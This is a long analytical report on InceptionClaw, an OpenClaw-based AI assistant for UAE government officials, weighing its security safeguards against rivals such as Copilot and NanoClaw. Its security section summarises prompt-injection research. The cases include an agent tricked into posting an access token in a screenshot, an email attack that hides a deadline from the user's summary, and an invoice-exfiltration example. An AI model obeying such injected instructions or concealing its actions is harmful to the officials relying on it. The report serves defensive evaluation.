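Anthropic also found that the standard isolation software held up well, while the filter that failed was one it had written itself. By the same logic, a tester should start with the parts Inception added to OpenClaw, because they are newer and fewer people have examined them.

A managed secrets vault encrypts passwords and access tokens. In stronger designs, a separate program uses the credential on the assistant's behalf, so the model never sees it. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested what can happen without this separation. They gave an OpenClaw agent access to a computer's stored passwords and assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent agreed that posting an access token in Telegram would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. The testers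 then reset the agent, which erased its memory of the exchange, and asked for a screenshot, which it posted in the chat with the token visible.

Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing such access, but it's hard to dispute their main conclusion that an agent can't reveal a secret it never had. A vault doesn't prevent misuse of the access itself, though, so an assistant could still send the wrong email without knowing the password.

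### Reviewed, signed and ranked skills

According to G42, Inception reviews the code of every skill, audits its dependencies (the outside code it relies on) and signs it. To sign a skill, Inception would use a private key to compute a signature from the skill's files. The customer's system would then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed even a single character in the files.

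A valid signature proves that someone with Inception's key approved that exact version of a skill, but the skill may still be harmful if the reviewer missed something or someone stole the key. Review and signing would still have kept out most of the crude password-stealing skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace.

Reviewers have to read a skill's instructions as carefully as its code. According to *How to Secure OpenClaw Against Prompt Injection*, 91% of the malicious skills that the security company Snyk confirmed on the public marketplace relied mainly on prompt injection. An ordinary code scanner could approve a skill whose only harmful part is a paragraph of English. A signature also doesn't cover content the skill reads later. Anthropic gives the example of a connector that passes every malware check and then loads a document with hidden instructions.

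A tiered skill risk model presumably sorts skills by the harm they could do and applies stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. Reading a calendar might be in the lowest tier and deleting files in the highest. The sorting can go wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to label 120 software tools from their descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each category of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan also repeated the labelling for ten difficult tools, and five of them got different labels on different runs.

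Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous tools, and Inception could label a small catalogue by hand. A harder problem is that the risk depends on how the assistant uses a skill. Sending the same email to a colleague or to a journalist takes the same skill, so a useful model has to rank the action as well as the skill.

### How well do defences against prompt injection work?

OpenClaw has some defences that Inception could have kept. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenClaw puts randomised markers around untrusted text, removes invisible characters and, by default, blocks several high-risk tools when requests come in over the web. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) uses OpenClaw's hooks to add checks at ten points, from the incoming message to the outgoing one. Keeping OpenClaw's code unchanged makes its security updates easier to install.

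How well a defence performs in tests depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to break it, as three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a perfect score for the August version against known attacks that arrive through connectors. In separate OpenAI tests, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 20.0% of cases when they could try up to 15 times.

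Anthropic published the Gray Swan figures in July, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes them. GPT-5.5 did about as badly as Sol, at 20.8%, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse, at 43.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 let through 2.0%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose which results to publish, but a tenfold gap is large enough for a buyer to ask why InceptionClaw uses only OpenAI's models.

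A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38). The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some situations but attempts succeed fairly easily in others. An attacker would do better to look for a vulnerable situation than to repeat the same email.

An attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, the model InceptionClaw probably started with, and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic reports. OpenAI found the attack with a model trained to invent new attacks, so ordinary criminals may not have known it in May. Core42 offered GPT-5.6 only from Sweden, so until GPT-6 Sol became available in the UAE in September, customers may have had to choose between using the more resistant model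 and keeping their data in the country.

In a small test of attacks by email, an OpenAI model again did worse than one from Anthropic. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists a success rate of 20% (10 of 50 cases) against GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and 2% (1 of 50) against Claude Opus 4.6.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 situations. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

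In one situation, which resembles a use InceptionClaw advertises, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The percentages probably overstate how often a single email would work today, because Dziemian and colleagues let the attackers see the whole conversation beforehand, which a stranger normally can't do, and the models are now old.

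In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), checks outside the model protected secrets better than defences that relied on the model itself. An automated attacker launched more than 20,000 attacks to extract secrets from nine set-ups, changing its approach after each failure. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and GPT-5.4 with its default safety settings revealed all its secrets within ten rounds. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

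That method suits secrets with a recognisable form. Code can block an outgoing message that contains a known password, but it can't easily detect a paraphrase of a minister's negotiating position.

Combining defences helps too. With safeguards switched on, the share of attempts that hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. For Opus 5 it fell from 3.7% to zero, with one filter scanning incoming text and another blocking dangerous actions, The Decoder reports. Both results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. But *MetaPI* (2026) tested existing defences against attacks that adapted to them, mainly on a DeepSeek model, and found none that kept the agent both secure and useful.

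### How carefully do people approve requests?

The human-in-the-loop inbox, where "high-stakes" actions wait for approval, is meant to catch what the other layers miss. Suppose that 1,000 officials each handle 50 approvals a week and that 1% of the requests are wrong. If the officials catch 90% of those 500 wrong requests, 50 still go through each week.

Catching 90% of the wrong requests would be exceptionally good. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers were each asked to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four types of approval screen. The last column applies the volunteers' error rates to the 500 wrong requests.

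| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Errors a week among 1,000 officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 275 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 217 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 163 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 121 |

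More information clearly helped, but the gain from arranging it better was too small to be certain in a study of this size. Fifty decisions a week would take an official about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 with the best screen. The error rate could be higher in real use than in the study, because people tend to stop looking for something that turns up only once in a hundred requests.

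Context matters because a wrong action can look harmless. In one of the study's examples, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a short description gives the user no reason to refuse.

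Yan ran a larger experiment with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Nearly nine in ten allowed a harmless call to the airport, and the approval rate without that call was 32%. About a third let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

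Letting participants set their own rules made the protection worse. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. An organisation that wants a firm limit should probably set it centrally instead of leaving it to each official.

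People are even worse at noticing that an assistant is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with an assistant that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the assistant's method and didn't check its answer. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were quick to check.

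Too many permission requests make human review less reliable. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of requests. Most of those were presumably fine, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, and recommends showing users whether an action can be undone.

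Anthropic reduced the number of approval requests by 84% when it confined Claude Code to a sandbox and let it work freely inside. Inception could do something similar by letting the assistant write drafts without approval and having it ask only before actions that reach outside the organisation or can't be reversed. Without a definition of "high-stakes", an outsider can't tell how many requests an official should expect each week.

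### Audit trails and spending limits

A tamper-proof audit trail usually chains its entries together. Each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. This makes tampering detectable but not impossible. If Inception kept the only copy, an insider could rebuild the whole chain, but a ministry could guard against this by regularly saving the latest fingerprint on its own systems.

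After an attack, the log helps investigators find out which messages the attacker saw and which other officials received the same email. But Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions have steered an agent into leaking data, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. For investigators to explain the leak, the log would also have to include the text the model read beforehand. It would then contain the ministry's confidential mail and need as much protection as the mailbox.

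Spending limits stop an assistant that gets stuck in a loop or receives a flood of messages. ToolHalla describes a test in which an email assistant ran up more than $500 in model costs because every incoming email used tokens. A limit would have capped the bill, but it might also have let an attacker stop the assistant's alerts by sending thousands of emails to use up its budget. A sensible design would set a separate limit for unknown senders.

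### A supplier asks for new payment details

Suppose a ministry pays a building contractor 400,000 dirhams (about $109,000) every month. Two days before the next payment, a thief posing as the contractor emails a procurement official. The thief claims that the company has changed banks and asks the ministry to use a new account, which belongs to the thief.

Ibrahim lists procurement among the assistant's potential uses, but none of the connectors Inception names links to a payment system. The assistant would therefore probably try to change the supplier list in SharePoint or tell the finance office about the new account.

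| Layer | Likely effect on the fraud |
|---|---|
| Zero-trust network access | None, because the email arrives through the ordinary mail system |
| Prompt injection defence | May catch a hidden command, but probably not a polite request to use another account |
| Curated skill marketplace | None, because the assistant uses genuine skills |
| Managed secrets vault | None, because the thief doesn't need a password |
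| Infrastructure isolation | None, because nothing tries to leave the machine |
| Agent-as-employee isolation | Prevents the change if the official has no right to edit supplier accounts |
| Tiered skill risk model | Should place a change of payment details in the highest tier and hold it |
| Human-in-the-loop inbox | Gives the official a chance to refuse |

The risk model should stop the fraud. It is ordinary program code, which instructions in an email cannot override, and it should recognise that the action would change a bank account and hold it for approval. TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments and checking every tool call against the user's own permissions. The language model's judgement would be a poor substitute. *MetaPI* found that attacks which alter a task the agent is already doing succeed more often than attempts to make it do something different, and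 updating a supplier's details is a normal part of procurement.

The assistant might get around the hold by accident. If it wrote to the finance office, "The contractor's new account is as follows", that would be an internal email and might fall into a low tier. The finance office would also be more likely to trust a message from a colleague than one from the supplier. Inception could prevent this with a rule that holds any message containing an unfamiliar bank account number. Such numbers have a fixed format, so a program can find them reliably.

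Much then depends on what the approval screen shows. A prompt that reads only "Update supplier record?" invites a quick click. A better screen would show the official that Thursday's 400,000 dirhams will go to a new account, that the request came by email, and that the sender's address differs from the one in the contract. Hossain and colleagues add that the system should check again if any detail changes after approval, because otherwise the assistant could enter a different account number from the one the official approved.

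Even a perfect screen can't establish who owns the account. The official should phone the contractor on a number from the contract, not one from the email. Finance departments used this check long before AI assistants existed, but the assistant makes it easier to skip because the request looks as if someone has already dealt with it. If the payment goes out anyway, the audit trail may help the ministry alert the bank quickly. The spending limits probably won't help, because G42 seems to mean limits on the cost of running the assistant, not on the ministry's payments.

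### Who answers for an approved action?

If the procurement official clicks "approve" and the money disappears, the log will show the official's name beside the decision. The log would often show a user's approval in less serious cases too. In Yan's experiment, 148 unrequested actions went ahead under participants' own rules, and a person had approved 133 of them, so an auditor who looked only at the log would blame the user for 90% of them.

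There is a reasonable case for holding officials responsible for what they approve. They already sign letters that other people have drafted, and approval means little if the person who gives it bears no responsibility. Excusing every mistaken click would also encourage carelessness.

Approving a task on screen is only partly like signing a letter. An official can read the whole letter and question the person who wrote it, but the approval screen may show one line of a task that took the assistant 12 steps. If the screen leaves out the relevant fact, or the official has to clear 50 requests between meetings, the click shows that a person was present but is weak evidence that they made a real decision.

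A fairer division would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The official would answer for ignoring a clear warning, and the ministry for giving staff too many requests, too little training or more access than their jobs need. Inception would answer if the screen was misleading or the assistant did something other than what the official had approved. The contractor would still expect to be paid, so the ministry would probably bear the loss first and then try to recover it.

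Inception hasn't published contract terms that settle any of this. Under a product sheet heading about removing compliance risk, it promises that guardrails, audit logs and human approvals "ensure every action is controlled". A ministry should get that promise into the contract. The contract should also require keeping a copy of the screen the official saw when approving an action, because without it nobody could later tell whether the approval was careless or reasonable.

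### What outside evidence is there?

There seems to be no public, independent evidence about InceptionClaw's security. Inception and G42 name no penetration test, certificate, independent auditor or incident record for the product. The safeguards may still work well, and the companies may share such documents privately with serious buyers, but no one else can currently check how well the safeguards are built.

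The most useful evidence would be a penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in. They should test the version and model that the customer will use, with normal connectors switched on, and be able to adapt their attacks after each failure. They should also measure how much legitimate work the assistant still completes, because it could pass the security test by refusing every request.

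The number of attempts also matters. If *n* independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A hundred failed attacks rule out only rates above about 3%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, and even those would cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of.

ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard, covers how an organisation manages information security, including access rights and its response to incidents. Certification to it would give some assurance about Inception's vault and networks, but wouldn't measure how often the assistant follows instructions in a malicious email.

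An incident record would show how the layers perform with real users. Inception could publish the number of injection attempts it detected, the share of approval requests that officials refused, the errors that officials discovered later and the time it took to install each OpenClaw fix. A record with no incidents would be weak evidence of safety unless Inception also published the number of users and how it looks for attacks, because many successful injections show the user nothing unusual.

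## Is it the first of its kind, and what else could a ministry buy?

InceptionClaw may well be the first assistant of its kind from an Emirati company, but Microsoft's staff were already using a similar one when InceptionClaw launched. Two months later, the Abu Dhabi government announced that it had chosen Microsoft's Copilot as its standard AI tool. A ministry can also get much of the same software for free, if it has the engineers to run it.

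### How much of the "first" claim holds up?

G42 claims that InceptionClaw is the "first enterprise agentic AI super assistant" to be both native to the UAE and "sovereign by architecture". The claim depends heavily on its qualifiers. Without the word "enterprise", OpenClaw came first by more than five months. "Agentic" excludes chatbots that only answer questions. "Super assistant" has no agreed meaning, so it doesn't affect the claim.

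The qualifier "UAE-native" matters most, because it excludes every foreign rival. By March 2026 the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai had announced services based on OpenClaw. 404 Media reported that Microsoft had been testing an OpenClaw-based assistant called ClawPilot on its employees since March. According to GeekWire, ClawPilot had more than 3,000 daily users inside Microsoft on 1 May, four days before InceptionClaw's launch, up from 100 a week earlier. Outsiders couldn't buy ClawPilot, but InceptionClaw was also available only to its maker's executives at launch.

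The claim "sovereign by architecture" is harder to judge because sellers use "sovereign" in several senses. InceptionClaw is sovereign in the sense that its supplier is Emirati and promises to keep data under UAE jurisdiction, but not in the sense that no foreign company can switch it off, since it relies on OpenAI's models.

Another Emirati product, Abu Dhabi's government services app TAMM, already renews identity cards, books doctors and pays parking fines, "sometimes before you ask" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*). Unlike InceptionClaw, which is for officials, TAMM is for residents dealing with the government. G42 cites no survey of rival products, so the narrow version of its claim is plausible but unproven.

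### Copilot with processing in the UAE

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the obvious alternative for a ministry whose mail and documents are already in Microsoft 365. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that "qualified" UAE organisations could have their Copilot data processed in its Dubai and Abu Dhabi data centres from early 2026. Mansoor Al Mansoori, chief executive of G42 International, welcomed the plan in the announcement, which Zawya carried. In May 2026 G42 promoted InceptionClaw by saying that mistrust made general-purpose assistants "unusable for enterprise workflows".

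The Abu Dhabi government evidently found Copilot usable. In July 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it had given Copilot to 26,000 civil servants in 27 government bodies, on top of 9,000 existing licences, for a total of 35,000. The department also made Copilot the standard AI productivity platform for the emirate's government. The announcement doesn't include figures on how many licence holders use Copilot regularly. Still, the rollout is a much larger commitment than any that G42 announced for InceptionClaw at its launch.

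The department says all AI processing for these licences takes place within the UAE, which goes further than Microsoft's general promise. Microsoft promises in-country processing "under normal operations", and a footnote limits this to language models hosted on Azure OpenAI. Copilot also offers models from Anthropic. Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out longer tasks, uses Anthropic as a subcontractor by default, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. An official who gives Cowork a confidential file might therefore be using a model the promise doesn't cover. Administrators can restrict which models staff use, and the department may have done so.

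Microsoft also treats storing data in a country and processing it there as separate offers, so a ministry would need both in its contract.

Ordinary Copilot mostly waits for a request. In November 2026 Microsoft made a new start screen, Home, generally available. It shows recent activity and suggests tasks for Copilot, according to Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Home serves some of the same purposes as InceptionClaw's morning brief, but the official still has to open the app. Cowork can take over a whole task, but it asks for approval before acting.

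### What became of ClawPilot

ClawPilot became Microsoft Scout, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 2 June, four weeks after InceptionClaw's launch. Like InceptionClaw, Scout runs on OpenClaw, and the two products' advertised functions overlap heavily. Scout arranges meetings across time zones, prepares material for them, blocks out time before deadlines and warns about stalled decisions.

The two companies also describe similar safeguards. Each Scout agent has its own entry in the customer's staff directory, so administrators can see which agent did what. Sensitive actions can require a person's approval. Microsoft also applies the customer's existing confidentiality labels before the agent sends or writes anything. If a ministry has already labelled its documents, this could prevent some leaks without new rules.

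A ministry that wanted all its data processed in the UAE could hardly have accepted the early version of Scout. It could send data outside Microsoft 365 to other services that run language models, such as GitHub's, and Microsoft required administrators to agree to this explicitly before their staff could sign in.

In September Microsoft renamed Scout "Autopilot". According to *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026), it now runs in the cloud with its own identity, memory and workspace, and keeps working while its user is away. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, said the autonomy and flexibility of such agents also make them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". It is unclear whether Autopilot can do all its processing in the UAE.

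Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage, which could become expensive for software that runs continuously. Half-hourly checks for 35,000 officials would cost about $1.5 million a month, using the earlier rough estimate of $43 per user a month based on Core42's prices. Microsoft's bill could be quite different, but a ministry would want a spending cap from any supplier.

404 Media obtained an internal Microsoft strategy document with a plan to "make people addicted" to Scout before adding more functions. The wording may be careless, and nearly every software company wants frequent use. But an official is better off with an assistant that often stays silent, and a supplier that measures success by daily use has a reason to make it interrupt more. Usage-based billing adds to that incentive.

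Microsoft began rolling out Autopilot on 17 November, but only to members of Frontier, its early-access programme. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in that week's announcements, of which only 76 were generally available. It advised customers to "Believe Copilot when you see it", and the same caution applies to InceptionClaw.

### NanoClaw and hosted OpenClaw services

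NanoClaw is a much smaller open-source alternative to OpenClaw. Gavriel Cohen wrote it after finding security gaps in the agents he was using at a marketing agency. Its core is about 500 lines of code, which a person could check in roughly eight minutes, according to VentureBeat. Cohen contrasts this with programs of half a million lines that nobody reviews. His comparison somewhat understates how much code NanoClaw relies on, because those 500 lines depend on much larger programs, including the software that runs the containers. But the small core makes it easier to check the part that decides which agent receives which message.

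NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which are closed-off packages holding a program and the files it needs. The software company Docker adds a small virtual machine around them, so an attacker who broke out of a container would still be confined. If one official's assistant installed a malicious skill, the skill couldn't easily reach a colleague's files. But this isolation, like InceptionClaw's, wouldn't stop leaks through the official's own email account.

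Finer permissions would help with that. When NanoClaw announced its work with Docker, it said it was still building controls that would let an agent read email but not send it, or spend only up to a limit. By September, Cohen was describing a gateway with detailed controls, audit logs and human approvals, and a design that keeps passwords away from the agent, according to The Enterprise AI Show's *Securing AI Agents in the Enterprise*. He also reported interest from government groups. NanoClaw has scheduled tasks and memory, so it could produce a Sunday brief. Docker lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord as NanoClaw's chat apps, so a ministry that works in Teams might have to build its own link.

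A hosted service such as Tencent's is easier to start with because the supplier runs the software, but the supplier then also holds the credentials for the mailbox, as Inception does. For a UAE ministry, a Chinese host would revive the American worries that G42 spent years trying to settle. China has also restricted OpenClaw in its own government agencies, which is another reason for caution.

### Running OpenClaw in-house

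A ministry could also run OpenClaw itself, since the code is free. United Nations University did something similar when it built a service that gives each user a separate OpenClaw workspace. OpenClaw had no suitable way for many people to sign in, so the university wrote its own sign-in system, which accepts Google, Microsoft and corporate accounts. It did this without changing OpenClaw's code, which should make updates easier to install. A ministry would need staff who could do the same work and keep the service running.

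The OpenClaw project is trying to make this easier. On 29 September 2026 it announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a free platform for managing agents in sensitive environments. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) acknowledges that few organisations had really deployed such agents and that most IT departments banned them by default. The platform keeps different groups of users apart and lets the customer replace the language model or the sandbox, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026). The American companies Red Hat and NVIDIA contributed to it. Like OpenClaw, it uses the MIT licence, according to Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026).

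Less than five months after InceptionClaw's launch, the OpenClaw project began giving away OpenClaw Enterprise, software that lets an organisation manage many assistants. This is awkward for Inception, because software for that purpose was apparently its main addition to OpenClaw. But OpenClaw Enterprise hasn't reached version 1.0, and a cautious ministry would probably wait. Inception could also adopt parts of it and concentrate on connections to local services such as UAE Pass.

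The language model is the other difficulty, because a ministry that ran OpenClaw in its own building but used an online model would still send the text of its emails outside. NVIDIA's NemoClaw offers ready-made configurations that combine OpenClaw with NVIDIA's open models, access limits and activity monitoring. They can run in a cloud or on NVIDIA hardware, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses*. A ministry with its own chips could therefore keep the mail, the agent and the model in one place, though it might have to accept a weaker model.

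### The options compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, except that InceptionClaw's availability is as announced in May.

| Product | Acts unprompted | Place of processing | Separation between users | Open code | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionClaw | Yes | UAE, according to G42, but unclear for some connected services | Separate credentials, according to G42 | OpenClaw only | Early access by application |
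| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Partly, through suggestions | UAE for qualified customers, with limits on which models | Each user's Microsoft 365 permissions | No | On general sale |
| Autopilot, formerly ClawPilot and Scout | Yes | Unknown for the UAE | Separate identity and workspace for each agent | Mostly closed | Early-access programme |
| NanoClaw | Yes, on a schedule | Customer's choice | Containers inside virtual machines | Yes | Free download |
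| Tencent's OpenClaw service | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for the UAE |
| OpenClaw Enterprise, run by the ministry | Yes | Ministry's choice | Part of the platform | Yes | Free, not yet at version 1.0 |

Data location no longer separates InceptionClaw from Copilot as clearly as G42's marketing implies, but it is still important as a minimum requirement. The UAE's Cybersecurity Council requires government bodies, banks, and telecoms and energy companies to store and process data inside the country, according to Yasser Shawky of the software company Informatica, who was interviewed in *Microsoft brings AI data processing to UAE to boost compliance* (Alomar, 2025).

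### A local supplier or a large foreign one?

The main argument for a local supplier is control. Inception is subject to Emirati courts, and its engineers are in the same city as many of its likely customers. A ministry there would probably have more influence over Inception's plans than over Microsoft's. If the ministry needed a link to UAE Pass or an installation on its own premises, Inception would have a commercial reason to provide it, while Microsoft has to design for customers worldwide.

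A global supplier can also change its settings for a whole region at once. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, published by a licensing consultancy on schneider.im, reports that Microsoft introduced "flex routing", which can let Copilot process European customers' data outside the EU unless an administrator acts. That change concerned Europe, not the UAE, but it suggests that a customer should specify the place of processing in its contract instead of relying on a default setting.

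One reason to choose Microsoft is that it already holds the ministry's mail, whereas InceptionClaw would give two more companies access to it. Microsoft has also published far more about how its controls work, so a security team has something to check before the ministry buys.

Microsoft's size also helps. According to Microsoft (2026), customers have registered more than 50 million agents since May 2026 in Agent 365, its system for supervising them. Many of those agents may do very little, but a company with that many customers is likely to hear about common failures early. The drawback is that a flaw in a widely used product gives attackers more targets.

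The choice between suppliers may also be less clear-cut because, according to Al Bayan, G42 announced in July that Inception42 would work with Microsoft to put AI agents into practical use.

Copilot is the sensible choice for an Abu Dhabi department that mainly wants summaries and drafts on request, since the government has already bought the licences. InceptionClaw would add a second cost and a second set of access rights. The best reason to accept these is that it works unprompted under a promise of UAE jurisdiction. Ordinary Copilot doesn't work unprompted, and Autopilot may not yet be able to do so inside the country. A department with access to both could give them the same mailbox for two weeks, with sending switched off, and compare their briefs.

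Federal ministries and the other emirates have more choice, because Abu Dhabi's licences don't cover them. Core42 doesn't allow Secret material on its Microsoft-based cloud. A ministry could handle that material with NanoClaw or OpenClaw as part of an isolated system, but only if it can hire people to maintain the system for years. If it can't, it would probably be safer to keep the assistant away from Secret material.

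## Who uses it, and what has happened since the launch?

No organisation outside G42 has publicly said it uses InceptionClaw. Searches in English and Arabic found no named customer, user count, contract renewal, price or new version since May 2026. The only users G42 has identified are Inception's own executives. Ibrahim reported on launch day that the rollout to the rest of the group was under way, but neither G42 nor Inception seems to have published how many people received the assistant or how often they use it.

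Use of InceptionClaw outside G42 is likely to be small, confidential or nonexistent. In 2026 Inception publicised agreements with an Abu Dhabi government department in February, a Mubadala company in May and Microsoft in July. If a ministry had adopted InceptionClaw and agreed to be named, Inception would probably have issued a press release. A ministry does have good reason not to reveal which assistant reads its minister's mail, because an attacker could prepare for it. Inception can also update a hosted service every week without announcing a new version, so the lack of announcements doesn't mean the product hasn't changed.

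Within a week of the launch, the May agreement gave Inception a way to reach customers. Solutions+, a consultancy and services company owned by Mubadala, became the main point of contact for Inception's products across the Mubadala group and for other clients in government and business (Solutions+, 2026). Plans also include ready-made connectors and close links with Oracle software, which many organisations use for finance and purchasing. Such connectors could be useful for InceptionClaw, because none of the connectors Inception has named for it reaches a finance system, but the announcement doesn't mention the assistant. Inception's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, called the agreement "a validation", but Mubadala owns part of G42, so the agreement is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated buyer.

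### The federal programme

In April 2026, the month before the launch, the UAE Cabinet created a large potential market for products like InceptionClaw. It announced a plan to move half of the federal government's "sectors, services, and operations" to AI agents within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, one of the country's vice presidents, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the task force carrying it out. Ministries are to introduce agents in phases, and the results of each phase will guide the wider rollout.

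Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, also said that the government would judge ministers and directors general on how quickly and how well they adopted the new methods. Ministers under that pressure might like a product that G42 advertises as easy to set up, but they could also end up buying agents that their staff hardly use.

On 20 May, 15 days after InceptionClaw's launch, more than 400 ministers and senior officials met at a national retreat in Abu Dhabi. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) describes the four agents that the federal government launched there:

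- The **procurement** agent helps purchasing teams with finding suppliers and with their other routine steps.
- The **tax audit** agent helps to verify data and review taxes.
- The **customer happiness** agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
- The **technical support** agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

The government didn't name a supplier for any of the four. Each helps a department with a task it repeats often, so a ministry can measure whether the work gets faster. An executive assistant's benefits, such as a better-prepared minister, are much harder to measure, so InceptionClaw may fit the federal programme less well than Inception's procurement software.

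At the same retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, head of the state oil company ADNOC, said that the company had more than 115 agents in functions such as finance and human resources. He said it had also trained 20,000 employees to build agentic AI models for their own jobs, of which 3,000 were active. He gave a usage rate of 80% over 90 days, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. G42 could publish similar figures for InceptionClaw without revealing anything about a government customer.

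The federal programme has since acquired its own platform, FedAI, a shared system on which federal bodies can build and run AI agents. The Cabinet approved it in November together with a strategy for AI agents, according to Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. FedAI gives ministries access to leading models and lets them share agents that work. An "Agent Control Tower" supervises the agents, and AI systems and people continuously audit it.

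FedAI sounds a lot like Catalyst, Inception's platform, which also offers tools for building agents, a place to share them and a command centre. FedAI could compete with Catalyst or use it underneath. Seventeen companies and organisations have joined as partners, as The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) also reports. Faisal names five of them: Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE company Arabic.AI. Inception42 may be among the other twelve.

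The strategy also requires at least 90% of the government's agentic models and systems to run on secure government infrastructure. The announced version of InceptionClaw uses GPT-5.x models that almost certainly run on Microsoft's cloud. It would count toward that 90% only if officials accepted Microsoft's cloud as government infrastructure, or if Inception installed a version with a different model on a ministry's own machines. Otherwise it would have to fit within the remaining 10%.

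The government is also planning a personal assistant for the public, called Mira. Residents, visitors and businesses will be able to type or speak a request without knowing which department handles it. The rollout starts in March 2027, and the government plans to have all its services on Mira by the end of that year. InceptionClaw, by contrast, has never had a public timetable for general sale.

### Abu Dhabi's agreement with Inception

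The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a separate plan to become the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027. On 10 February 2026, its Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced an agreement with Inception to use AI in the internal work of the emirate's government bodies. The agreement came three months before InceptionClaw's launch, but it remains the clearest evidence that a government wants Inception's products.

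The work starts with purchasing and staffing. In purchasing, Inception's software is meant to register suppliers automatically, help write requests for proposals and handle repeat orders through "virtual purchasing assistants". In staffing, it matches Emirati job seekers with employers on Mawaheb, the emirate's talent platform. The system will use data on who was hired and who stayed to improve later matches.

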